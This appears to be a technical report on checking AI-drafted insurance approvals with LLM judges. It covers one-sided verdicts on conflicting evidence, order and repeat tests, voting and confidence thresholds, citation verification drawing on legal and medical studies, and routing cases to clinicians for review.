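Xu's study tests what judges do when the evidence conflicts and they are free to report the conflict. It uses 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for which human annotators gathered evidence and chose one of four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough evidence. The annotators had labelled 150 of the 285 as conflicting. The judges received the annotators' evidence, so a failed search could not explain a one-sided verdict.

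The instructions strongly favoured the right answer, "conflicting". They listed four situations that called for it, told the judge not to answer "refuted" in such cases, and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". When a judge still picks a side on a claim labelled "conflicting", Xu calls this a cherry-pick override.

One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a warning about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

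The panel gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Xu then tested four newer models individually, first with the same instructions and later with neutral ones that only named the four labels and briefly explained each:

| Judge | One-sided verdicts, detailed instructions | One-sided verdicts, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
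| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

An insurer that only adds "conflicting" to its list of labels should therefore expect results closer to the last column. In a third version, Xu removed the worked examples and the list of situations but kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to pick a side. GPT-5.6 Terra did as well as before and Claude Sonnet 5 almost as well, while the other two models did much worse. Xu's paper is inconsistent about whether the detailed instructions also led to more false reports of conflict, so the insurer should count those on its own cases.

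The panel also picked a side on 6 of the 35 claims (17%) labeled "not enough evidence". So the judges probably underuse labels that leave the question open in general, not just when evidence conflicts.

The study's main weakness is that nobody has independently confirmed the conflicting labels. Xu planned a human audit but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers examined 20 claims. One reviewer considered three claims truly conflicting and the other considered two, with no overlap. A separate reading found that nine of the 20 had no clear test of whether they were true, often because they gave no dates or used words such as "unfair". Some of the one-sided verdicts may therefore be reasonable, and the percentages measure disagreement with the dataset's labels rather than confirmed errors. An insurer can avoid part of this problem by asking precise questions, such as whether the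 patient attended physiotherapy for six weeks before the request.

### Judges that had the other side in view

A judge that returns a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence may have misread the evidence, or it may have been able to identify the conflict. To find out which, Xu gave each of the four newer judges the same claims and evidence again in a fresh session, without its earlier verdict. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with an exact quotation for each.

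GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45, or about two thirds for each. On clear claims that they had judged correctly, they wrongly reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. The test didn't work well enough on the other two models, which failed to identify many conflicts that they had reported themselves. Even for the first two, the test shows only that the model could find the conflict when asked. It may not have found it while producing the verdict.

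In a second experiment, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases its own list included opposing evidence. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases. A simple program can catch these cases without a second model by checking whether the list has entries on both sides.

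Making the list also reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it wrongly labelled 11 more clear claims as conflicting. Most of its improvement came from using the label more often. The insurer should keep the list as a check on the verdict even if it improves the verdicts only a little.

### Order and repeat tests

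The order of documents in a file should not affect a decision, but it often affects a model's answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second.

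Judges that compare two answers have the same weakness. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of chatbot answers containing advertisements, had eight judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. On average, 31.4% of their decisions were inconsistent when the order was swapped, and even the most consistent judge had a rate of 24.4%.

A verdict that changes after a swap is more likely to be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with only 47–51% for those that changed, which is about as often as a coin toss. The stable verdicts were still wrong in about a third of cases, so stability is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

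Repeating a case with the options in the same order tests whether the verdict varies at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority. Each model was perfectly consistent on roughly three in ten tasks, but on another 28% of tasks, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. Some of this variation may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. The answers were also chosen to be similar in quality, so verdicts on clear cases would probably vary less.

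Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed about 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The insurer needs fewer because it is looking for unstable cases, not the model's most common verdict. It can run each draft approval three times, twice in the original order and once in reverse, and send the case to a person if any verdict differs. The reverse run is essential because a judge that always picks the first document will give the same verdict every time the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges with near-perfect repeatability and a severe bias towards one position.

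The company that hosts a model can also affect its verdicts. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with the same instructions and cases, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims, or 22%. The insurer should repeat its tests when the host changes, even if the model's name stays the same.

A judge can also contradict itself when the form of the question changes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to score answers individually and then compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the comparison contradicted the scores in 23.3% of pairs, for instance when the lower-scored answer won. Some preferences were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

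TrustJudge reduces these contradictions in two ways. For scores, it averages the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned them, instead of taking the most likely one. For comparisons, it adds each outcome's probabilities from both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. The share of contradictory scores fell to 14.9%, and the share of five-answer groups with circular or otherwise inconsistent preferences fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

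A judge can become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate, and averaging can hide the cases a person should see. Suppose the insurer's judge gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 when the letter comes first and 0.4 when the log does. The average is 0.65, so the combined verdict is "supported", even though the judge's verdict changed with the order. The insurer should run the order test before averaging, and can use the combined verdict for cases that pass.

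### Why votes and thresholds leave errors behind

When two judges disagree, the insurer has a good reason to involve a person. In Yagubyan's study, the two models preferred the same answer on only 76% of tasks. A majority vote discards such disagreement. All three votes were available for 27 of the Xu panel's 28 one-sided verdicts. In 14 of these cases the judges were unanimous, so no voting rule could have helped. In the other 13, one judge declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it.

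Confidence was little better at identifying the errors. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it correctly judged a clear claim. Sixteen of the 28 one-sided verdicts had a confidence of 0.90 or more. A higher threshold would have stopped more of them, but also many correct verdicts. The face-mask verdict would have passed even at 0.95. A confidence score reflects how strongly the model leans toward one label, and it can be high even when the evidence in the file is divided.

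Xu compared several ways of using the same panel:

| Rule | One-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 clear claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge reports it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority vote, confidence at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Majority vote, separate check for mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Both checks, confidence at least 0.85 | 8.7% | 64% |
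| Both checks, confidence at least 0.90 | 6.0% | 56% |

Every rule that catches more conflicts also gives fewer correct verdicts on clear claims. For the insurer, this mostly means extra reviews, because the software sends cases without a verdict to a clinician. Stricter rules are therefore more attractive in medicine than in a system where nobody reviews such cases.

### A separate check before the verdict takes effect

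The last two rows of the table use a two-stage rule, in which the judge proposes an outcome and another component decides whether it can take effect. Xu argues that giving a verdict and authorising it are separate jobs, so separate parts of the system should do them.

1. Another model, which does not see the judge's verdict, breaks the claim into smaller ones. It marks each as supported, refuted, mixed or lacking evidence. If any part is mixed, the software replaces a one-sided verdict with "conflicting", however confident the judge was.
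2. If the verdict is still one-sided, the software compares the judges' average confidence with the threshold. Below the threshold, it withholds the verdict, and the organisation can look for more evidence or send the case to a person.

In the face-mask case, the check marked the warning about lung patients as mixed, so the software changed the verdict from "refuted" to "conflicting" before it evaluated the confidence score of 0.96.

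The two-stage rule showed a modest gain over the confidence threshold alone. When each let through a one-sided verdict on about 28% of all claims, 20.0% of those verdicts were wrong under the two-stage rule and 20.7% under the threshold, a difference that could easily be chance. Which rule did better also depended on the share of claims that received a one-sided verdict. With both rules at exactly 28.8%, the two-stage rule did slightly worse, and at 25.6% it did better by about four percentage points.

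There is stronger evidence that the check is useful in addition to confidence. Xu ranked the individual judges' one-sided verdicts by how likely the claim was to carry the conflicting label, and the ranking was clearly better with both the check and confidence than with confidence alone. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu found a similar benefit on the health questions when they combined confidence with a detector for confident errors. With the misleading page first, the combined score improved accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the models answered about half of the questions. But they had trained the detector on examples with the same arrangement of evidence. A detector trained on other arrangements was worse than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the insurer would have to train and test its own detector on realistic files.

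Xu's check for mixed evidence found only 13 of the 28 one-sided verdicts and raised a false alarm on 21 of 100 clear claims. At that rate, the insurer would have about 1,575 needless reviews a month if all 7,500 of its monthly draft approvals were clear. Many of the false alarms may come from treating minor details as important. For example, the evidence overwhelmingly supported a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, but the check blocked the verdict because of a peripheral detail.

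The insurer's policy already lists the conditions that matter, so the insurer can run the check on those conditions only, instead of letting a model decide how to divide up the case. To test this, it can insert a conflicting note into some clear files, leave others unchanged, and count the missed conflicts and false alarms.

### Two notes about one patient

Suppose the insurer's draft approves a spinal scan under the six-week physiotherapy rule. The family doctor's letter of 4 May describes a completed six-week course that did not help. The physiotherapist's discharge note of 20 April lists sessions on 9 and 16 March and records that the patient did not return. The judge finds the approval supported, with a confidence of 0.97, and cites the letter. If the only test were a confidence threshold of 0.95, the insurer would pay for the scan without anyone noticing the discharge note.

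Three repeat runs give the same verdict, and so does a second judge. But the check for mixed evidence quotes both documents on whether the patient completed the course, and the judge lists the discharge note as evidence against approval. When the software puts the discharge note first, the verdict changes to "unsupported". Any one of the last three results is enough to block the approval and send the case to a clinician.

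The software should not simply prefer the later document. The letter is more recent, but the physiotherapist was recording her own sessions, and the doctor may have been repeating what the patient told him. The clinician should receive the conflict in a form that makes this easy to see:

| Item | What the clinician receives |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the patient complete six weeks of physiotherapy before the request? |
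| Evidence that she did | The exact sentence from the doctor's letter, with its date and a link to the full letter |
| Evidence that she did not | The exact entry from the discharge note, with its date and a link to the full note |
| Rule | The full policy clause, including any exceptions |
| How each author knew | The physiotherapist ran the sessions; the letter does not give the doctor's source |
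| Still unknown | Whether the patient attended another clinic after 16 March |
| Reason for review | The two sources conflict, and the judge's verdict depended on their order |

The two passages should be equally prominent, and the judge's verdict and confidence should stay hidden until the clinician writes down a conclusion. A summary such as "physiotherapy completed, minor discrepancy in attendance" would repeat the judge's mistake. The clinician also needs a way to ask the doctor a question and to record that the conflict remains unresolved.

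The most useful step here is to ask the doctor where the patient had her physiotherapy. If she moved to a hospital clinic in late March and finished the course there, both notes are accurate and the scan can go ahead. If the doctor was relying on her memory, the clinician has to find out why she stopped after two sessions and whether the policy makes an exception for that reason.

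## Unsupported citations: checking that the source exists, says it and applies

The doctor's letter and the discharge note in the last example were both genuine, and their only problem was that they disagreed. A citation can be unsupported even when nothing else in the file conflicts with it. The insurer should check the citations in both the draft decision and the judge's reasons, because an error in either can lead to a wrong decision being approved.

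### The check, step by step

Suppose a draft approval gives this reason: "The policy covers a spinal scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the patient finished six weeks on 24 April without improvement."

1. Split the reasons into claims. A model can do this. The sentence contains three claims, about what the policy covers, when the patient finished the course and whether it helped. Each needs its own citation, or a sound citation for the policy may seem to cover the other two. A claim with no citation fails at this step.

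2. Resolve each citation. This is a mechanical step. Software looks up the document, clause or case number in an authoritative collection, such as the insurer's policy library or a court database, and compares the title and date it finds with those in the citation.

3. Find the passage. The judge has to quote the exact words it relies on, and software searches the source for them, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. If the quotation leaves words out, the software should pass on the whole paragraph, because the missing words may be an exception.

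4. Test whether the passage supports the claim. A second model can usually do this, choosing between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. An expert decides when the meaning of the passage is in dispute.

5. Test whether the source applies to this case. Software can compare the patient's name, the plan, the jurisdiction and the dates on which a policy version was in force. A clinician has to decide whether a guideline for uncomplicated back pain suits a patient who has had cancer, and a lawyer whether an earlier case is similar enough to follow.

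The first step, dividing the text into statements to check, affects all the others. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic review of automated judges in healthcare, describes VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries against patients' records. When VeriFact's developers divided the text into whole sentences, 19.8% were not valid statements for checking, compared with 0.4% when a model broke the text into smaller claims.

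A general web search is a poor substitute for an authoritative collection when checking that a source exists, because real papers now cite works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone in papers on four large research sites. A search for an invented title may therefore find a real paper that cites it.

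In law, checking that a source applies also requires checking whether later courts have overturned or set aside the ruling. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends using a citator, a service that tracks this. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool covers more than 18 million US citations. The tool shows that a case exists and where to read it, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

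### Invented cases in court

Court cases provide the best public record of citations to sources that can't be found. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about filings with invented citations or other fabricated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

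The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small "all things considered". The database includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so it is weak evidence of the rate per filing. Citations in general may not be becoming reliable either, since a model that stops inventing cases may still misdescribe real ones.

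In an English case in April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record relied three times on *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a judgment that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), a chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record in October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered the error.

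The prosecutor said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian law newspaper Закон і Бізнес. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled on 29 October that the error did not change the outcome.

The CPS says its rules require a person to check AI output. In this case a second person had approved the decision, but the false citation stayed in the record for almost six months. A lookup would have shown within seconds that the citation was false, so it makes sense to have software run this check every time, no matter who wrote the document or how senior the person signing it is.

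### Real medical sources that do not support the claim

In medical answers, by contrast, the more common problem is a real paper that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested AI agents that could search biomedical databases while answering open research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a real paper. Of those that did, 15.9% did not support the claim, according to a model acting as judge. With a judge from a different model family, the figure was 10.6%. Medical experts have not yet checked either estimate.

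At those rates, 1,000 citations would include about 7 faulty ones that a lookup could catch and 105 to 158 that it would miss. But the balance depends on the field. Jeong cites another study in which almost 54% of references in mathematical writing were fabricated.

In one of Jeong's examples, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real, indexed article about eyes. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial in its text, so only the identifier was wrong. Software that compared the trial's name with the cited article's title could have flagged the mismatch without evaluating the medical claim.

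Older models did worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on medical questions and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of their responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figure for responses is higher partly because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

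The result also depends on how much of the source a checker may read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with an exact quotation after every claim. Software checked that each quotation was in the cited section. A model then judged whether the quotations alone were enough to establish the claim:

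| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | After a fresh search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted accurately, but its quotations often supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that a drug suits adults over 40 with diabetes and quote a passage that mentions the age but not the diabetes. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections again, they found full support for 316 of the 414 claims that the original quotations had not fully supported. Most of these failures were therefore poor quotations rather than baseless claims, and a second search could fix them. In contrast, 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not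 match the source.

### LegalCiteTrust

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested citations in long Chinese legal research reports. They started with 13,622 legal research documents, kept the 72 that relied most heavily on statutes and cases, and turned each into a research task. Systems received the main question and a list of subtopics, then wrote a full report. The evaluation extracted every law and case they cited, along with the claim it was meant to support, and applied three tests:

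| Test | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | Law and article found and in force, or case found | Law found, but expired, not yet in force or without a recorded status | Not found |
| Fidelity: does the report describe it accurately? | Consistent, or only a minor omission | Leaves out something important, or paraphrases a law loosely | Conflicts with the source, or is irrelevant |
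| Applicability: does it support this claim? | Supports it | Supports part of it, or the report stretches it too far | Contradicts it, or is irrelevant |

The three scores, $E$, $F$ and $A$, are multiplied for each citation, and a report's Trust score is the average over its $N$ citations:

$$\text{Trust} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i F_i A_i$$

A citation to a real law in force scores 1 for existence. If the report leaves out an important condition and the law supports only part of the claim, the citation scores 0.5 on each of the other two tests, and its overall score is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A zero on any test makes the overall score zero.

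Some of the failures show why the tests need to be separate. One report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the researchers could not find in any legal source. Another cited a real appeal judgment but said the court had treated a transfer of land rights as a gift. One of the parties had argued this, and the court had rejected it. An exact quotation of that party's argument would have passed the third step of the procedure, so whoever checks that a source supports a claim needs to see the paragraphs around the quotation.

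The third report claimed that people cannot freely revoke a gift of property in a divorce agreement, and cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law. The article is real, but it contains the general rule that a donor may revoke a gift before transferring it, which supports the opposite conclusion.

Li and colleagues also scored each report for coverage of the required topics and for support, meaning how much legal authority it supplied. The final score is the sum of coverage and support, multiplied by Trust, with a maximum of 2.

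| System | Trust | Coverage | Support | Final score | Citations in 72 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui, a legal product | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 360 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 176 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 609 |
| Deli_DR, a research agent | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 819 |
| Deli_LegalAI, a legal product | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 841 |
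| Qwen_DR, a research agent | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1,381 |

Systems with more citations generally had lower Trust scores, partly because cases were harder to cite correctly than laws. A case search tool raised Qwen3.6 Plus's case citations from 4 to 146 and its support score from 0.32 to 0.49. It also gave the model more real authorities to misuse, and Trust fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

Farui's top Trust score is misleading because every report counts equally in the average, and a report without citations automatically gets full marks. Averaged over its 360 citations, Farui's existence score for laws was 0.66, the lowest of the seven. The insurer should measure errors per citation and count uncited claims separately, or a system could improve its score by citing nothing.

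Another scoring rule gives a citation full marks for fidelity or applicability when there is too little material to judge it. This is reasonable for a benchmark that does not want to penalise a system twice, but it would be dangerous in a live system. An insurer should treat "could not check" as an abstention and either find the missing material or send the case to a human reviewer.

#### Revising a report after the check

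Li and colleagues then gave a model the results of the check and had it revise the reports that Qwen3.6 Plus had written with law and case search:

| Feedback for the revision | Trust | Support | Case citations | Applicability of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original reports | 0.74 | 0.49 | 146 | 0.83 |
| Existence results only | 0.81 | 0.45 | 104 | 0.76 |
| Existence, fidelity and applicability | 0.89 | 0.42 | 74 | 0.95 |

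Removing invented sources helped, but the average applicability of the remaining cases was lower than before. Full feedback improved all three scores. It also halved the number of cases cited, so some of the gain came from deleting citations, and the reports supplied less authority. The process that produced the feedback also graded the revisions, which probably raised their scores. A fresh review by lawyers would better show whether the reports had improved.

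#### Agreement with experts

A legal expert checked 837 of the automated results. The expert's labels matched the automated ones about 90% of the time, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82. Kappa for the numerical scores was slightly higher, at 0.87, because some different labels carry the same score.

For laws, the judge agreed with the first expert at a kappa of 0.84 on fidelity and 0.80 on applicability. A second expert who labelled the same items agreed with the first at 0.73 and 0.83, so the judge did about as well as another lawyer. But the first expert had led the work on the judge's rules, which probably made it easier for the judge to agree with that expert. Li and colleagues describe the results as agreement with their protocol rather than proof of legal truth, and advise against using the scores to replace professional review.

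The lowest figure, 0.73, was for whether a case exists, supposedly the most mechanical question. One likely reason is that the databases can lack a genuine case, which the software then counts as unverifiable. The insurer should therefore treat "not found" as a failed search and not record the case as "invented" until someone has looked elsewhere.

### Checkers that never open the source

A model can judge a citation without reading the source, and sometimes it will be right because its training covered the subject. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how well this works. They planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning, then asked 12 AI reviewers to find them. Eleven of the reviewers ran on both sets. Each set had 45 citation errors, ranging from a slightly misquoted figure to a reversed conclusion.

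Skepthical, an automated reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, always retrieves the cited papers and checks the claims against them. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. The runner-up, Claude Code with detailed instructions, also had access to the papers but never retrieved one.

Skepthical lost its advantage in machine learning, where it found 53.3% of the errors, compared with 60.0% for Claude Code and 57.8% for the best single models. General knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 machine learning errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

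A patient's record and an insurer's policy are more like the astrophysics papers, because a model cannot have learned their contents in training. The software should therefore open the source and give the judge the relevant passage, rather than a search tool it may not use. Even then, many errors may go undetected, since Skepthical still missed more than half of the planted errors in astrophysics with retrieval.

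Retrieval led to few false alarms. On copies without planted errors, 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly wrong. Those figures cover all its flags, including ones about mathematics and general problems, so they don't measure how often it would flag a sound citation.

### Two opposite errors

A checker can pass a real source that does not support the claim, for example by accepting the eye study as evidence about a vaccine. This tends to happen when the source and the claim share a topic or wording. At the insurer, a clause on knee scans may closely resemble the clause on spinal scans and even specify the same six weeks. If the checker passes the wrong clause, the draft looks better supported than it is, and a busy reviewer has less reason to question it.

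A checker can also flag a correct claim because the file lacks the fact that would confirm it. A test of VeriFact, which checks statements against hospital records, compared its verdicts on 13,290 statements about 100 patients with those of three clinicians. The best version agreed with the clinicians on 92.7% of sentences, but it often marked statements written by the patients' own doctors as "Not Supported". Genovese and colleagues attribute this to doctors mentioning details that were not in the electronic record. For example, a doctor may know from a conversation that the patient stopped a drug in March, even though nobody entered it.

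The label "not supported" is then misleading about the patient, even though it describes the file accurately. This matters most when a refusal depends on the label. If the insurer's software treats "no support for six weeks of physiotherapy" as "the patient did not do six weeks of physiotherapy", the insurer could refuse the scan because a clinic failed to send its notes. The insurer needs separate labels for claims that the source contradicts and claims that the file cannot settle.

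Changing the checker's strictness will reduce one of these errors and increase the other. If the checker requires a quotation to prove every detail, it will reject many true claims, as it did with Claude Opus 5. If it accepts partial support, it will pass claims whose unproved detail decides the case. More evidence can reduce both errors, and VeriFact's agreement with clinicians improved when it retrieved more facts from the record.

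### What 1,000 citations would produce

Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 citations, of which 5% are bad. The checker catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones:

| | Bad citations | Good citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Passed | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Almost half of the alarms are false, although the checker is right about 96% of good citations. There are simply 19 times as many good citations as bad ones. If $p$ is the share of citations that are bad, $d$ the share of bad ones the checker catches and $f$ the share of good ones it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

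$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

In this example, 54% of the checker's alarms are true (0.045 divided by 0.083). If only 1% of citations were bad, the same checker would raise 9 true alarms and about 40 false ones per 1,000 citations, and reviewers might reasonably start to ignore it. If 16% were bad, close to Jeong's higher estimate, it would raise 144 true alarms and 34 false ones, but miss 16 bad citations.

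The 90% detection rate in this example may be too high. At the rate Skepthical achieved in astrophysics, the checker would find 23 of the 50 bad citations and pass 27. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately made some of their errors subtle, so the insurer's rate could be better, but the insurer should measure it by planting known faults in its own files. Rereading passed citations is a slow way to measure it, because a random sample of 200 from the 917 would contain only about one of the five errors missed at a 90% rate.

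False alarms also add up within a case. If a draft has five sound citations and each has a separate 4% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one will be flagged is 18%. Across 7,500 draft approvals, that makes almost 1,400 wrongly flagged drafts a month. The insurer cannot send all of those to clinicians, so it needs a way to clear the simple ones first.

### What to repair and what to send to a person

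The insurer can return a citation for repair when the fault is in the reference and the right source is known. It should send the case to a person when the fault casts doubt on the decision itself:

| Result of the check | Next step |
|---|---|
| Quotation too short or inexact | Search the same source for a full, exact passage |
| Identifier leads to the wrong document, but the text names the right one | Correct the identifier |
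| Citation to an old version of the policy | Run the judge again with the version in force on the relevant date |
| Deciding document missing from the file | Ask the clinic for it; if it does not arrive, send the case to a clinician |
| No such source, and no close match | Send to a person, who also checks the draft's other citations |
| Source contradicts the claim | Send to a person |
| Source is real, but may not apply to this patient or dispute | Send to a clinician or lawyer |
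| Citation fails again after one repair | Send to a person |

Refusals already go to a person, so repairing a fault in one only improves the file the clinician receives. A fault that could not affect the outcome, such as a wrong page number in a background remark, can go back for repair without delaying the case.

Every corrected citation needs the whole check again. In June 2026, Techdirt's *ai hallucinations* page carried a report that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had filed a brief with fake cases and then a corrected brief with more of them.

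Repairs also give bad citations another chance to pass the checker. Suppose the model replaces the sources of all 45 bad citations that the checker caught with others that are just as poor. If the checker again catches 90%, it will pass four or five of them, and the number of missed errors will rise from 5 to about 10. A second repair would add fewer, but by then the model would be searching for whatever passes the checker, so one repair per citation is a sensible limit.

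The software should also compare the reasons before and after the repair. If the model deleted a citation but kept the claim, the claim has no support and fails the first step. If it deleted the claim as well, the judge has to decide the case again without it. An approval that rested on "the patient finished six weeks of physiotherapy" may have no basis once that sentence is deleted, even if the remaining citations are correct.

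## Building the review queue and sharing out the cases

A draft approval can fail several checks at once. For example, it may rest on conflicting notes and cite the wrong policy clause, and the judge's confidence may be below the threshold. The insurer therefore needs a single rule for deciding what happens to each case, and enough reviewers to read the cases sent to them.

### One routing rule

The software takes every case through five steps, in this order:

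1. Mandatory review. Denials, partial approvals and delays go to a person, whatever the judge's verdict. If the ground is medical, that person is a clinician.
2. Contradictions. A draft approval goes to a person if material evidence conflicts, the judge's verdict changes between runs, or two judges disagree.
3. Unsupported citations. The software tries once to repair a simple fault. The case goes to a person if the repair fails or the fault casts doubt on the decision.
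4. Abstentions. The software asks for any missing document. If the judge still gives no verdict, or its confidence is below the calibrated threshold, a person takes over.
5. Random sample. The software accepts the remaining verdicts, then picks some at random for a person to check.

The contradiction check comes before the citation check because a repair can hide a conflict. If the judge's reasons cite both the doctor's letter and the discharge note, the model might "repair" them by dropping the note. The threshold comes after both checks because a repair makes the judge run again, and its confidence may change. A repaired case also goes back to step 2, since the new verdict may have new problems. The sample comes last because it has to represent the verdicts that the insurer accepts.

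The software should run every test even on a denial, so that the clinician can see where the problems are. An urgent request goes to the front of the queue, whichever step sent it for review.

Letting the best automated judge break ties saves reviewers' time but can leave many errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models labelled citations, and a person settled the 378 cases on which the models disagreed. On whether the source supported the facts, each model matched the person in only 43–67% of these cases. Low figures are partly inevitable, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. But even the best of the six would have been wrong about a third of the time as a tie-breaker.

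### Why accepted verdicts need random checks

The first four steps look for signs of trouble, so they miss errors that show none. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem can get worse over time. In the paper's model, the software learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky results make one confidence level look reliable, the software stops sending those cases to experts and never gets the evidence that would correct this mistake.

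They tested this on medical exam questions, using agreement between 20 attempts as the measure of confidence. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the same answer every time, it was right only 79% of the time. Treating the level of agreement as the chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from expert reviews. Their remedy is to assume the model is worse than it looks until enough reviews have come in. Reviewing a random sample is simpler, and it continues to provide evidence if the judge later gets worse.

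Suppose the insurer accepts 6,700 verdicts in a month and has people check a random sample of 300. If they find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident, as in the threshold test, that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to about 67 of the 6,700 verdicts could still be wrong. If they find three errors, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%, or roughly 170 verdicts.

After $n$ checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. Three months without an error would lower that limit to 0.33%, or about 22 cases a month, provided that nothing important had changed in that time.

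The sample also shows how well the earlier steps work. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed answers as

$$\text{error rate} = \pi \times \frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

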